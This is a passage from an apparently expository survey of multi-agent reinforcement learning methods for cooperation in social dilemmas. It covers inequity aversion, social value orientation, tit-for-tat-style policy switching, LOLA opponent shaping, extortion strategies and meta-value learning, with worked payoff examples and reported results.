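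Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in two sequential social dilemmas, where cooperating takes a whole policy rather than a single action. In Cleanup, five agents collect apples from an orchard for a reward of 1 each. Waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows the growth of the apples until none appear. An agent can clear the waste, but it earns nothing for this and can't pick apples meanwhile. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and begins with too much waste for any apples to grow, so none appear unless some agent cleans. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers, so agents cooperate by leaving some apples unpicked. In both games, an agent can also give up 1 unit of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

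The agents compare running totals of their rewards, in which each reward counts for less over time. Comparing rewards step by step would make little sense because the agents get apples at different times.

Actor-critic agents without the extra terms failed to cooperate in either game. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term settled into having two agents clean consistently, and the group's total return was high. The envy term didn't help there. In Harvest, the envy term was more useful than the guilt term. One envious agent among five was enough to sustain the apples because it fined agents that took too many, though the fines wasted a lot of reward.

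Hughes and colleagues also delayed the extra terms, and the benefit disappeared. This is perhaps the best evidence for placing concern for others in the reward. The link between a greedy act and an empty orchard much later is hard for a value function to learn, and the extra term penalizes the act immediately.

The conditional behaviour in the two-player example may not carry over to the larger games. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because cooperation required everyone in the group to have the guilt term. That evidence is ambiguous, since cooperation in a mixed group would also fail if the guilty agents stopped cleaning once others took advantage of them.

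### A preferred division of reward

McKee and colleagues give each agent a target for how reward should be divided, known in psychology as its social value orientation. They express a division as an angle, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. If only the agent receives anything, the angle is 0°. An equal division gives 45°, and if only the others receive anything, the angle is 90°. The agent's reward is

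own payoff − k × |target angle − observed angle|

where k sets the strength of the preference.

This rule gives conditional or unconditional cooperation, depending on the target angle. In the running example, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both produce an angle of 45°. With that target and a large enough k, the agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, as an inequity-averse agent does. With a target of 90°, it cooperates with both, so a defector can exploit it.

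McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. These are the average group returns at the end of training:

| Targets in the population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | −10 |
| All 45° | 666 | 1 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

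The populations with a 45° target did barely better than the selfish ones. One likely reason is that an agent can satisfy a preference for equal shares even when everyone is equally poor. Another is that McKee and colleagues chose k by testing populations of altruists, so that value may have suited the other agents poorly.

The altruists earned high returns, but very unequally. Every agent prefers the others to receive the reward, yet someone has to take it, so most of the agents ended up working for the group while a few collected the apples. On a scale where 1 means equal returns, these populations scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, while the mixed populations whose targets averaged 75° scored 0.76 and 0.87. Within the one mixed population that McKee and colleagues examined closely in each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste in Cleanup and more often spared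 the last apple of a patch in HarvestPatch.

### Matching a co-player's niceness

Inequity aversion and social value orientation require the agent to know what others earn. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) removes this requirement with an agent, called an imitator, that measures how its co-player's actions affect its own return. The imitator trains alongside an "innovator", whose reward is only its own payoff.

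The imitator learns two value functions. V estimates the imitator's future return from the innovator's current situation, and Q estimates the same return once the innovator has chosen an action. The niceness of that action is

Q(s, a) − V(s)

or how much better off it leaves the imitator than expected. Suppose an innovator in the running example cooperates half the time. Its cooperation gives the imitator 4 more than its defection does, so, counting only the current round, cooperating has a niceness of +2 and defecting −2. The imitator adds up the niceness of the innovator's actions, giving recent ones more weight, and does the same for its own. Its reward includes a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two totals.

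The result is a graded version of tit for tat that the agent can learn in games where no single move means "cooperate". Eccles and colleagues tried it in Coins, a game in which two players each earn 1 for any coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 when the other takes a coin of their colour. The learned niceness averaged −0.35 for taking the imitator's coins and almost exactly zero for taking the innovator's own, which is correct because only the former harms the imitator. Selfish innovators took fewer coins of the other player's colour when they trained with imitators, but they fell short of the near-perfect cooperation that an earlier method achieved by switching between two ready-made policies. Eccles and colleagues suspect that an abrupt switch gives a learning partner a clearer signal than gradual matching.

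In Cleanup, one innovator and four imitators far outperformed a group of selfish agents. In a typical episode, the innovator periodically went to clear waste, and several imitators joined it. Imitators that copied the innovator's choice of actions but received no reward for matching its niceness did no better than selfish agents.

The method requires the imitator to see the innovator's situation and actions. The imitator evaluates both players with one pair of value functions, so the players must have the same available actions and the same payoffs. The method therefore does not cover agents with unequal abilities or unequal stakes.

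### Where the concern could come from

In all of these designs a researcher wrote the social preference, but in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) an evolutionary process finds it. Each agent's reward is its own payoff plus the output of a very small neural network, whose inputs are based on the rewards of all five players. Reinforcement learning trains the agent's policy under that reward. On a slower timescale, the evolutionary process copies and mutates the reward networks that score best. The agent also keeps separate value functions for its payoff and for the social term, so an observer can read each part of its expected return.

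When each agent had its own reward network, met partners at random and passed on its network according to its own return, evolution produced little concern for others. Groups earned about zero in Cleanup, the same as agents with no reward network, and did only moderately better than those agents in Harvest. Wang and colleagues raised performance to roughly the level of hand-designed inequity aversion either by matching cooperative agents with one another or by giving all five players the same reward network and scoring it by the group's total return. Matching cooperative agents did not help when they had no reward network.

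The best networks differed between the games. In Cleanup it was enough to treat other agents' rewards as good, while in Harvest the network needed components of opposite sign, possibly to discourage others from taking too many apples. A concern term that suits one dilemma may therefore be wrong for another. Wang and colleagues also tried using the agents' value estimates as inputs instead of their past rewards. This version was generally worse and less stable, probably because value estimates are of little use until the agents have learned to make them accurately.

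In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Bowen Baker (2020) instead randomised how much the agents' rewards depended on one another during training and left the agents uncertain about these relationships. This uncertainty gives an agent a reason to pay attention to how others treat it. Baker reports that reciprocity emerged in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that reputation and team formation emerged in other games. The social preferences are part of the training conditions, and the agent learns from them to make its behaviour depend on what others do.

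### Incentives that follow the rewards

Some methods have agents reward or penalise one another by a fixed amount. If all the payoffs in the running example became ten times larger, the dilemma would be the same, but a penalty that used to outweigh the temptation to defect might now be too small. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) propose DRIVE, a method that calculates the incentive from the rewards themselves.

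An agent that has just done at least as well as its value function predicted sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts this reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. The sender adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. Suppose an agent repeatedly exploits a cooperator whose average has fallen to 0. The exploiter sends its reward of 5, gets back −5 and ends up with 0, while the cooperator ends up with 5. The temptation and the sucker's payoff are swapped, so cooperating is now better whichever move the other agent makes. The full swap takes time because the neighbour's average has to fall first. After a long run of mutual cooperation that average is about 4, so a first defection still leaves the defector with about 4, roughly what it would have earned by cooperating.

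Altmann and colleagues ran each method 20 times in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in Coins with two and four players, and in Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and a fixed-token method did about equally well in the larger games. When they made the rewards grow, shrink or oscillate during training, DRIVE largely kept its level of cooperation, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero, while the fixed-token method's performance dropped in almost every case.

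Their comparison is less informative about inequity aversion. They set β at 0.05, the value from Hughes and colleagues, but their table of modified payoffs implies that β must exceed 1/3 in their prisoner's dilemma, so inequity aversion should fail at 0.05 whether or not the rewards change. The threshold, (T − R)/(T − S), stays the same if every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number or increased by the same constant. A suitable β should keep working under such changes, at least in the two-player game.

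DRIVE is also open to abuse because it depends on agents reporting truthfully. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false responses could lead to unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation. If no agent follows the protocol, they all go back to ordinary selfish learning.

### Cooperation "for the wrong reasons"

*Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans et al., 2023) objects that agents with changed objectives may cooperate "for the wrong reasons". With w = 0.5, the agent cooperates because its modified reward removes the dilemma and makes cooperating always the better move, not because it has discovered that cooperating benefits it when a partner reciprocates. We therefore learn little from this case about how self-interested agents come to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues make a similar objection to training every agent on the group's total reward, which they say "assumes away the problem"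 of how altruism emerges in individuals.

One answer is that a designer always chooses the reward. Altmann and colleagues call it "standard reward-design practice" to adjust the immediate payoffs so that cooperation becomes individually rational, and researchers have applied the same idea to language models through moral rewards. For someone building a system, an agent that reliably cooperates may be good enough, whatever its reasons, if its partners can't exploit it.

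People have social preferences too. In the dictator game, a person decides how much of a sum of money to give an anonymous stranger, who cannot respond. A purely selfish person would give nothing, but Hughes and colleagues cite experiments in which most people gave between 10% and 50%. In a simple grid version of the game, their agents with the guilt term also gave away apples they could have kept. If people cooperate partly because of such preferences, an agent that has them is a reasonable model of human cooperation.

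These answers justify the method as engineering and as a model of people, but they don't explain why an agent would have the preference. That question is harder to avoid after the experiments by Wang and colleagues, in which selection on individual success with random partners did not produce enough concern for others to solve Cleanup.

The objection does not apply to the innovator in the experiments by Eccles and colleagues, because its reward never included anyone else's payoff. It learned to clean the river because the imitators around it responded to what it did. Eccles and colleagues then filled a game of Cleanup with copies of an innovator that had learned to cooperate, and let them keep learning without any imitators. The copies soon cleaned less, and the group's return fell quickly.

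## Two learned policies and a rule for switching between them

In Cleanup, an agent cooperates by walking to the waste, clearing it for a while and walking back, and no single step is cooperative. The agents described so far have one policy each, so any cooperation has to come from their action values or their reward. A designer can instead train two policies, one that cooperates and one that defects, and add a rule for choosing between them. This is the most literal kind of meta-strategy, and the case for it is strong. Reinforcement learning is well suited to learning behaviour that takes hundreds of steps. Deciding whether to cooperate with a given partner is a much smaller problem, and game theorists already have good answers, such as tit for tat. An agent with both policies can also change its whole behaviour at once, while the eight-value agent needed hundreds of rounds to finish adjusting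 its values to a constant defector.

### Cooperating as a whole policy

"Cooperate" and "defect" must be defined for policies as well as for single moves. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) does this for games with many states, where one set of policies is labelled cooperative and a separate set defecting. Two agents each follow one of these policies from the same starting state, and each agent's payoff is the discounted total reward it can expect. Two cooperative policies give R each, two defecting policies give P each, and a mixed pair gives T to the defector and S to the cooperator. These four payoffs form an "empirical payoff matrix".

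The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least one starting state, R is greater than both P and S, 2R is greater than T + S, and players have a reason to defect, which can be greed (T > R) or fear (P > S). The prisoner's dilemma has both. Chicken, which has only greed, and the stag hunt, which has only fear, are milder games that also meet the definition.

The labels "cooperative" and "defecting" come from a measure of behaviour, such as how aggressive a policy is. Policies that score below one cut-off count as cooperative, those above a higher cut-off as defecting, and those in between as neither.

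Leibo and colleagues applied this to two games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples for a reward of 1 each, and each can fire a beam. Two hits remove an agent from the game for a while. Nobody gains or loses reward from a hit, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. Leibo and colleagues trained naive learners with deep Q-learning for 40 million steps in each setting, varying how fast the apples grew back and how long a hit agent stayed out. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removals were longer.

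The researchers classed policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperative, and those trained with scarce apples and long removals as defecting. They then drew two policies from each set, ran each possible pairing for an episode, entered the rewards in the matrix, and repeated this until the averages settled. Most of the settings that produced social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent with an aggressive partner never gets that time, which is why P is greater than S.

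In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within the capture radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Training with a wide radius and a large bonus for hunting together produced the cooperative policies, and training with small values of both produced the defecting ones. The resulting payoff matrices included prisoner's dilemmas, chicken and stag hunts.

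Larger neural networks made the agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn. Defecting in Gathering means hitting a moving rival, which takes more skill than picking apples, while cooperating in Wolfpack means hunting as a pair, which takes more skill than hunting alone. Since both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma matrix, the four payoffs can't explain the difference.

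More patient agents, those with a higher discount factor, defected more in both games. This is surprising because patience makes cooperation possible in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, the likely reason is that the benefit of removing a rival comes later, when the agent can collect apples without competition. Patience favours cooperation only if the delayed consequence of defecting is a punishment.

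None of these agents had both policies, however. Each learned one policy under conditions the researchers set, and the researchers sorted and paired them afterwards. Their work makes the choice between the two well defined, but it leaves open how an agent should choose.

### A running debit

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, introduced a method they call approximate Markov tit for tat. It starts by training two pairs of policies in self-play. In one run, each agent's reward is the sum of both players' rewards, which produces cooperative policies. In the other, each agent receives only its own reward, which in a social dilemma produces policies that defect.

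1. It begins with the cooperative policy.
2. After each action by the co-player, it compares two values: what the co-player can now expect, and what the co-player could have expected after the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen. Both values assume that the two players cooperate from then on. The difference is what the co-player gained by deviating, and the agent adds it to a running debit.
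3. When the debit passes a threshold, the agent changes to the defecting policy. It keeps this up for long enough that the co-player loses more than it had gained.
4. It then clears the debit and goes back to cooperating.

With the payoffs used throughout, a co-player that defects on a cooperating agent gets 5 instead of 4, which adds 1 to the debit. If the agent then defects for one round, the co-player does best by defecting too, getting 1 instead of 4. This loss of 3 outweighs the gain of 1, but it comes a round later, so it deters only co-players whose discount factor γ satisfies 3γ > 1, or γ > 1/3. Win-stay, lose-shift has the same threshold because it produces the same sequence of outcomes. Longer punishments also deter less patient co-players. The threshold falls to about 0.26 with two rounds of punishment and to 1/4 with endless punishment, the same as for grim trigger.

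Without errors, the debit threshold could be zero. But the agent learns its values by approximation, and small errors in the same direction would add up until it punished a partner who had done nothing wrong. A higher threshold prevents this but allows some exploitation. With a threshold of 2, the partner can defect twice without being punished. A third defection brings the debit to 3. One round of punishment would only just cancel that debit, so the agent has to defect for two.

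The debit measures what the co-player gains by deviating, rather than whether its actions match those of a cooperative policy. In a game with many steps, two perfectly cooperative players can move differently. In Coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points, a partner might take an unexpected route to a coin of its own colour. An agent that compared actions would register a deviation at nearly every step, but the detour adds nothing to the debit because the partner gains nothing from it. Comparing actions can also miss a defection, since the same step to the left can be harmless or a defection depending on the colour of the coin there, whereas values take the situation into account.

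The debit measures the co-player's gain, not the agent's loss. In the running example, a defection reduces the agent's payoff by 4 but adds only 1 to the debit. This makes sense for deterrence, because a punishment needs to outweigh the gain from defecting, however much harm the defection did. But a co-player can therefore hurt the agent without adding to the debit, as long as it gains nothing by doing so.

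Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins and in a version of Pong where a player who scores gains 1 and the other player loses 2, so cooperating means keeping the ball in play. The switching agents cooperated with one another and largely avoided exploitation by defectors. A selfish learner that trained against a fixed switching agent also learned to cooperate, because cooperating brought it the most reward. Eccles and colleagues' imitators fell short of this result.

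The method requires a lot of information. The designer needs the co-player's rewards to train the cooperative policies, and the agent needs an estimate of the co-player's values to track the debit.

### Reciprocal Q-Augmentation

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, build a similar agent that observes both players' actions but only its own reward, so it has to estimate its effect on the co-player without seeing the co-player's reward.

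It starts by predicting the co-player's response. A recurrent network reads the states and both players' past actions and condenses them into a short description of how the co-player is currently behaving. Another network takes this description, the current state and an action that the agent might choose, and outputs a probability for each of the co-player's possible actions. Training favours accurate predictions and penalises sudden changes in the description from one step to the next. (In the prisoner's dilemma both players move at once, so the co-player can't really react to the agent's move within the round. Any connection that the network finds there has to come from their shared history.)

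The agent then uses its own value function twice. Let a be its action, b the co-player's action and b̂(a) the predicted response to a. The two augmented action values are

cooperative: Q(s, a, b) + α × Q(s, b̂(a), a)

defecting: Q(s, a, b) − α × Q(s, b̂(a), a)

The added term is the value the agent would get if it made the co-player's predicted move and the co-player made the agent's. The agent uses this value in place of the co-player's, which it can't observe. It tries to raise the value under the cooperative policy and lower it under the defecting policy. The two formulas therefore differ in the sign of this term, and the size of its weight α may also differ.

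The running payoffs show the effect. This table counts only the current round, sets α to 1 and assumes that the prediction is correct.

| Agent's move, co-player's move | Plain value | Cooperative value | Defecting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The cooperative column matches that of an agent whose reward includes the co-player's payoff at full weight (w = 1). In it, cooperating is worth 3 more than defecting whatever the co-player does. In the defecting column, defecting is worth 5 more than cooperating, compared with 1 more in the plain values. Lerer and Peysakhovich's defecting policy is only selfish, while a policy based on this column would give up some of its own reward to reduce the co-player's.

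Swapping places makes sense only if the players have the same actions and similar interests. Morri and colleagues say that the payoffs must have the same order for both players but may differ in size. They tested this in a prisoner's dilemma where one player's payoffs were 4, 3, 1 and 0 and the other's were 9, 7, −2 and −4. Two cooperative agents still reached the best joint reward.

The last part is the test that triggers defection, which Morri and colleagues adapted from a cumulative-sum test that E. S. Page published in 1954 for continuous inspection. At each step, the agent calculates the value it would expect if the co-player followed the agent's own cooperative policy, and subtracts the value of what the co-player actually did. It adds the difference to a running total, which can't fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, the agent uses its defecting policy for K steps, resets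 the total and returns to cooperating.

The test uses the cooperative values, but their added term depends only on the agent's own action and the predicted response, so it cancels in the subtraction. The total therefore measures the value the agent itself has lost, whereas Lerer and Peysakhovich's debit measures the co-player's gain. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a defection against a cooperating agent adds about 3 to the total, though the defector gains only 1.

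The agent thus never learns how strong the temptation was, and the designer picks K. Suppose the threshold is 5. Two defections bring the total to 6 and earn the co-player 2 extra. One punished round lowers its payoff by 2, which only cancels the gain, so K must be at least 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent works out the length of the punishment itself, while here a poor choice of threshold and K could leave defection profitable. The test also allows occasional defections if the cooperative policy is imperfect. If that policy defects in 5% of rounds, a co-player can defect equally often without making the total trend upward.

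### What the switch adds

Morri and colleagues tested the switch against PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard policy-gradient method and the one that had cooperated least in their earlier comparisons. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an agent with only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 a round while the PPO learner earned 3.7, because the PPO learner had learned that it could defect without being punished.

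When the agent could switch, the PPO learner came to cooperate. Morri and colleagues tried this with policies that they had trained and frozen beforehand, and with policies that the agent learned during play. They also used a stag hunt and the traveller's dilemma, in which both players name a number from 2 to 10 and receive the lower one, plus 2 for whoever named it and minus 2 for the other. These are the joint rewards at the end of training:

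| Game | Best possible | PPO with itself | PPO with frozen switching agent | PPO with learning switching agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the same PPO algorithm defects against itself, exploits an unconditional cooperator and cooperates with the switching agent, which punishes defection. By the end of training, the switching agent was spending nearly all its time in its cooperative policy, so the threat of punishment was sustaining cooperation and the agent rarely had to punish.

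Morri and colleagues didn't test two switching agents against each other. In self-play, their agents used the cooperative policy without the switch. The missing test matters because two switching agents might have trouble after a false alarm. While one defects for K steps, the other's total rises, and the other may start its own punishment just as the first returns to cooperating. Two tit-for-tat players get stuck in the same way after one defects by mistake.

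Results were less favourable in CleanUp-Lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup in which each player can also "zap" the other, disabling it for five rounds. Two PPO learners had a joint reward of 14 ± 5, compared with 16 ± 2 for a PPO learner with a switching agent and 18 ± 5 for a PPO learner with an agent that always cooperated. There were only five runs of each pairing, so the order could easily be chance. The switch worked as designed but didn't visibly help. The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, against 31,000 for the purely cooperative agent, and its PPO partner cleaned somewhat more waste. But a zapped agent can't clean, so the punishment also damages the orchard that both players depend on. Morri and colleagues conclude that switching is less useful when the main difficulty is coordination. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, punishing a defector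 doesn't lower the punisher's own reward, since defecting is its best reply anyway.

### Degrees, safe fallbacks and experts

An agent can also cooperate by degrees. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) train a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, then blend them. At a cooperation degree of 0.7, the probability of each action is 70% of its probability under the cooperative policy plus 30% of its probability under the defecting policy. A recurrent network estimates the co-player's degree of cooperation from its recent moves. The network was trained only on the two extremes, but its estimates for blends in between rose almost linearly with the true degree. The agent smooths these estimates over time and replies with a slightly higher degree than the one it detects.

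That small extra is enough to get two such agents out of mutual defection. In Gathering and in a simpler fruit-collecting game, pairs that both started with the defecting policy ended up fully cooperative. If a partner never reciprocates, the agent loses only a little. Detection takes time, though, and became less accurate when the partner changed policy often.

M-Qubed, the work of Crandall and Goodrich (2011), in *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning*, has only one learned policy and a safe strategy to fall back on. Its learned part resembles the eight-value agent, with action values for remembered joint moves that all begin at the highest possible total. The safe strategy is the one that guarantees the best worst case, which in the prisoner's dilemma is to defect and get at least 1 a round. M-Qubed keeps track of its accumulated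 loss, meaning how far its total payoff has fallen short of that guarantee, and plays safe with probability

(accumulated loss / tolerated loss)¹⁰

The probability of playing safe is about 0.1% when the loss is half the tolerated limit, and 35% when it is 90% of the limit. If the loss ever reaches the limit, M-Qubed plays safe forever. Crandall and Goodrich prove that its long-run average can't fall below the guaranteed payoff in any repeated matrix game, and in their simulations two copies usually reached a good compromise. M-Qubed still holds its cooperation in action values, and the switch only limits how much it can lose by cooperating.

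Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, studied S++, an algorithm with many more options. It uses a description of the game to compute a set of "experts", which include the safe strategy, a simple learning algorithm, and strategies that offer the co-player a deal and punish deviations from it. It also keeps an aspiration level, the average payoff that it currently treats as achievable. It picks an expert whose best expected payoff is at least that high, follows it for several rounds, and then moves the aspiration level towards what it earned. If the level is 4 and the last few rounds brought an average of 1, a weight of 0.1 on the new result lowers the level to 3.7. In the running example, the safe strategy guarantees only 1, so that guarantee alone doesn't make it eligible until a long series of poor results has brought the level down.

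Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across the possible types of two-player, two-action games, using six measures of success and three game lengths. S++ ranked first or second every time. M-Qubed ranked between 14th and 17th in games of 100 rounds but between 3rd and 5th in games of 50,000, so it learns effectively but slowly. S++ reached mutual cooperation with people in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people did no better with one another. S#, a version that could also exchange simple messages about its plans, cooperated with people about twice as often when messages were allowed.

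In that study, the switching rule evidently mattered as well as the policies it chose from. When Crandall and colleagues combined the same full set of experts with more conventional selection rules, the resulting algorithms formed successful relationships in far fewer situations than S# did. S# also established cooperation faster and was more likely to maintain it.

*Coordinate to cooperate or compete* (Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues, 2016) describes a hierarchical agent that chooses at the top level whether to cooperate or compete. The agent infers a co-player's intentions from its movements, makes the choice, and then runs a planning procedure for that choice. Leibo and colleagues cite this work as a contrast to their own simple learners, because it builds much more structure into the agent.

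### Who writes the rule

Despite its success, this account does not fully explain how agents learn to choose. In both approximate Markov tit for tat and Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, the agent learns how to cooperate and how to defect, but a person writes the rule for when to do each. The agent's value function supplies the evidence, but a counter and a threshold determine the choice. It is unsurprising that an agent with tit for tat built in behaves like tit for tat. Morri and colleagues leave it to future work to have the agent learn the rule, including when to switch and for how long. S++ goes a little further, since its aspiration level depends on experience, but its designers wrote the rule that uses this level.

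An engineer may not mind a written rule, since it is easy to inspect and its threshold is easy to change. But the rule has to suit the game, and the CleanUp-Lite result suggests that a rule that works very well in one dilemma may do little in another. The rule also has to suit the number of players. Morri and colleagues study only two players, partly because a defection then has only one possible culprit and the punishment only one target. In a group of five around a dirty river, an agent that stopped cleaning to punish one free-rider would also punish the other three.

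The agent could learn the switch in the ordinary way, by treating "follow the cooperative policy for a while" and "follow the defecting policy for a while" as two actions and learning a value for each. The empirical payoff matrix would then be its payoff table. If that matrix is a prisoner's dilemma, the agent would need memory, patience and suitable starting values, just as the eight-value learner did. The problem is harder when the partner is also learning. Punishing a PPO partner benefits the agent only after the partner has changed its policy, which may take many games, and a naive learner has no way to credit the punishment with that change.

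## Values placed on policies and on how they will change

Punishing a partner that is learning can change how it behaves later. To account for that change, an agent needs a value function that doesn't treat the partner's policy as fixed. Several research groups have therefore designed agents that value the two players' policies together, by the reward they will bring as both players keep learning. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, call this value the meta-value.

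If the co-player currently always defects, an agent that also always defects earns 1 a round, and so does an agent that plays tit for tat, apart from its opening move. An ordinary value function therefore gives the two policies almost the same value. But if the co-player learns, their long-term results differ. Against always defect, the co-player can't improve, so the agent's average stays at 1. Against tit for tat, the co-player does better by cooperating, so over successive updates the agent's average might rise from 1 to 2, 3 and then 4, and stay there. If each update counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before it, always defect has a meta-value of 20 and tit for tat about 74.

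The best argument for the account is that cooperating with a learner is worthwhile because of what the learner learns from it, and only a value that covers the learner's later policies can measure that benefit.

### Why naive gradient learners end in defection

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained 50 pairs of naive learners on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each agent adjusted its probabilities in the direction that most increased its own expected return. The payoffs were −1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection and, when only one player defected, 0 for the defector and −3 for the cooperator. At the end of training the agents averaged −1.98 a round, almost exactly the payoff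 for mutual defection.

A simplified version with the running payoffs, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 4, shows what goes wrong. Let the co-player cooperate in a share q of rounds. The agent cooperates with probability a after the co-player cooperated, and with probability d after it defected. The average payoffs per round are then

agent: 1 − [aq + d(1 − q)] + 4q

co-player: 1 − q + 4[aq + d(1 − q)]

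The agent's payoff falls by q for each unit it adds to a, and by 1 − q for each unit it adds to d. A naive learner treats q as fixed, so it accounts only for the payoff it loses by cooperating and lowers both probabilities.

The co-player's payoff changes by −1 + 4(a − d) for each unit it adds to q. It therefore learns to cooperate only if the agent's probability of cooperating is more than 25 percentage points higher after cooperation than after defection. Two new agents with all their probabilities near one half have no such gap, and neither has a reason to create one, because being responsive benefits an agent only through what the other learns. Cooijmans and colleagues note that naive gradient learning finds tit for tat only if it starts close enough to it.

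### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, gives the agent a reason to be responsive. Write x₁ and x₂ for the parameters of the two policies, and f₁ and f₂ for the returns the players can expect from them. A naive learner climbs f₁(x₁, x₂). A LOLA agent climbs

f₁(x₁, x₂ + Δx₂)

which is its return after the co-player has taken one learning step. It assumes that the co-player is naive, so the step is Δx₂ = η × ∂f₂/∂x₂, where η is the co-player's learning rate. For a small step, the agent's return is approximately

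f₁(x₁, x₂) + Δx₂ · ∂f₁/∂x₂

The agent now asks how this sum changes with its own parameters. Foerster and colleagues hold the last factor, ∂f₁/∂x₂, constant and let only the co-player's step vary. The direction of the update is then

∂f₁/∂x₁ + η × (∂²f₂/∂x₁∂x₂) · (∂f₁/∂x₂)

The first part is the naive update. The extra term multiplies two effects: how a change in the agent's policy would alter the direction of the co-player's learning, and how much the agent would gain if the co-player's policy moved in that direction. Steering a co-player's learning is called opponent shaping, even when the co-player is not an opponent.

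In the simplified game, let a, d and q all be 0.5. The agent gains 4 for each unit of q. Raising a by one unit increases the co-player's incentive to cooperate by 4, and raising d lowers it by 4. The extra term is therefore 16η for a and −16η for d. With η = 0.1, the full update is −0.5 + 1.6 = 1.1 for a and −0.5 − 1.6 = −2.1 for d. The agent becomes more likely to cooperate after the co-player cooperates and less likely to cooperate after the co-player defects, so it moves towards tit for tat.

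In the experiments, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round. They played tit for tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive learners. Foerster and colleagues also asked whether a selfish designer would choose LOLA. Switching from naive learning to LOLA raised an agent's return from −1.99 to −1.28 against a naive learner, and from −1.54 to −1.04 against a LOLA agent. An agent that assumed its co-player was using LOLA got only −1.17 against LOLA, so the extra level of reasoning gave no advantage in that test.

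### Extortion

An agent that can steer a learner needn't steer it towards an equal division. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that a memory-one player can force a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, a result that *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes. If s₁ and s₂ are the average payoffs and P is the payoff for mutual defection, an extortioner enforces

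s₁ − P = χ × (s₂ − P)

with χ greater than 1. Each side of the equation contains one player's surplus over mutual defection, and the extortioner's surplus is always χ times the co-player's.

In the running example, an agent enforces χ = 2 if it cooperates two times in three after the co-player cooperates and never after the co-player defects. A co-player that always cooperates then gets 2.67 a round, a surplus of 1.67, while the extortioner gets 4.33, a surplus of 3.33. The co-player could refuse by defecting, but every defection lowers its own average, so a naive learner comes to cooperate. Here a − d, as defined above, is 2/3, well above the 1/4 that makes cooperating worthwhile.

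*The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out that tit for tat is the case χ = 1. Fair reciprocity and extortion belong to one family of strategies, and an agent moves from one to the other just by cooperating a little less often after cooperation. But extortion fails against itself, because if two players each enforce a surplus twice the other's, both surpluses must be zero.

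### Meta-Value Learning

LOLA looks one step ahead and assumes a naive co-player. Cooijmans and colleagues remove both restrictions by treating learning itself as a game. A state of this game is the pair of policies x that the players currently have, and an action is a change to one's own policy. The reward is f(x), the return those policies earn in the underlying game. The meta-value is the discounted sum of these returns:

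V(x) = f(x) + γ × V(x′)

where x′ is the pair of policies after both players have updated. Here γ discounts later updates; it is separate from the discount factor for rounds within the game. Each player has its own f and its own V, and it updates its policy by following the gradient of V, the direction in which V rises fastest:

new policy = old policy + α × (gradient of V with respect to one's own policy)

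The definition of V is circular because V depends on x′, which depends on the gradient of V. Q-learning has the same circularity and handles it by correcting a guess, and Cooijmans and colleagues do the same. They use a neural network that takes both policies as input and estimates V. The program simulates a series of policy updates that follow the network's gradient, compares each estimate V(x) with f(x) + γV(x′), and adjusts the network to reduce the difference.

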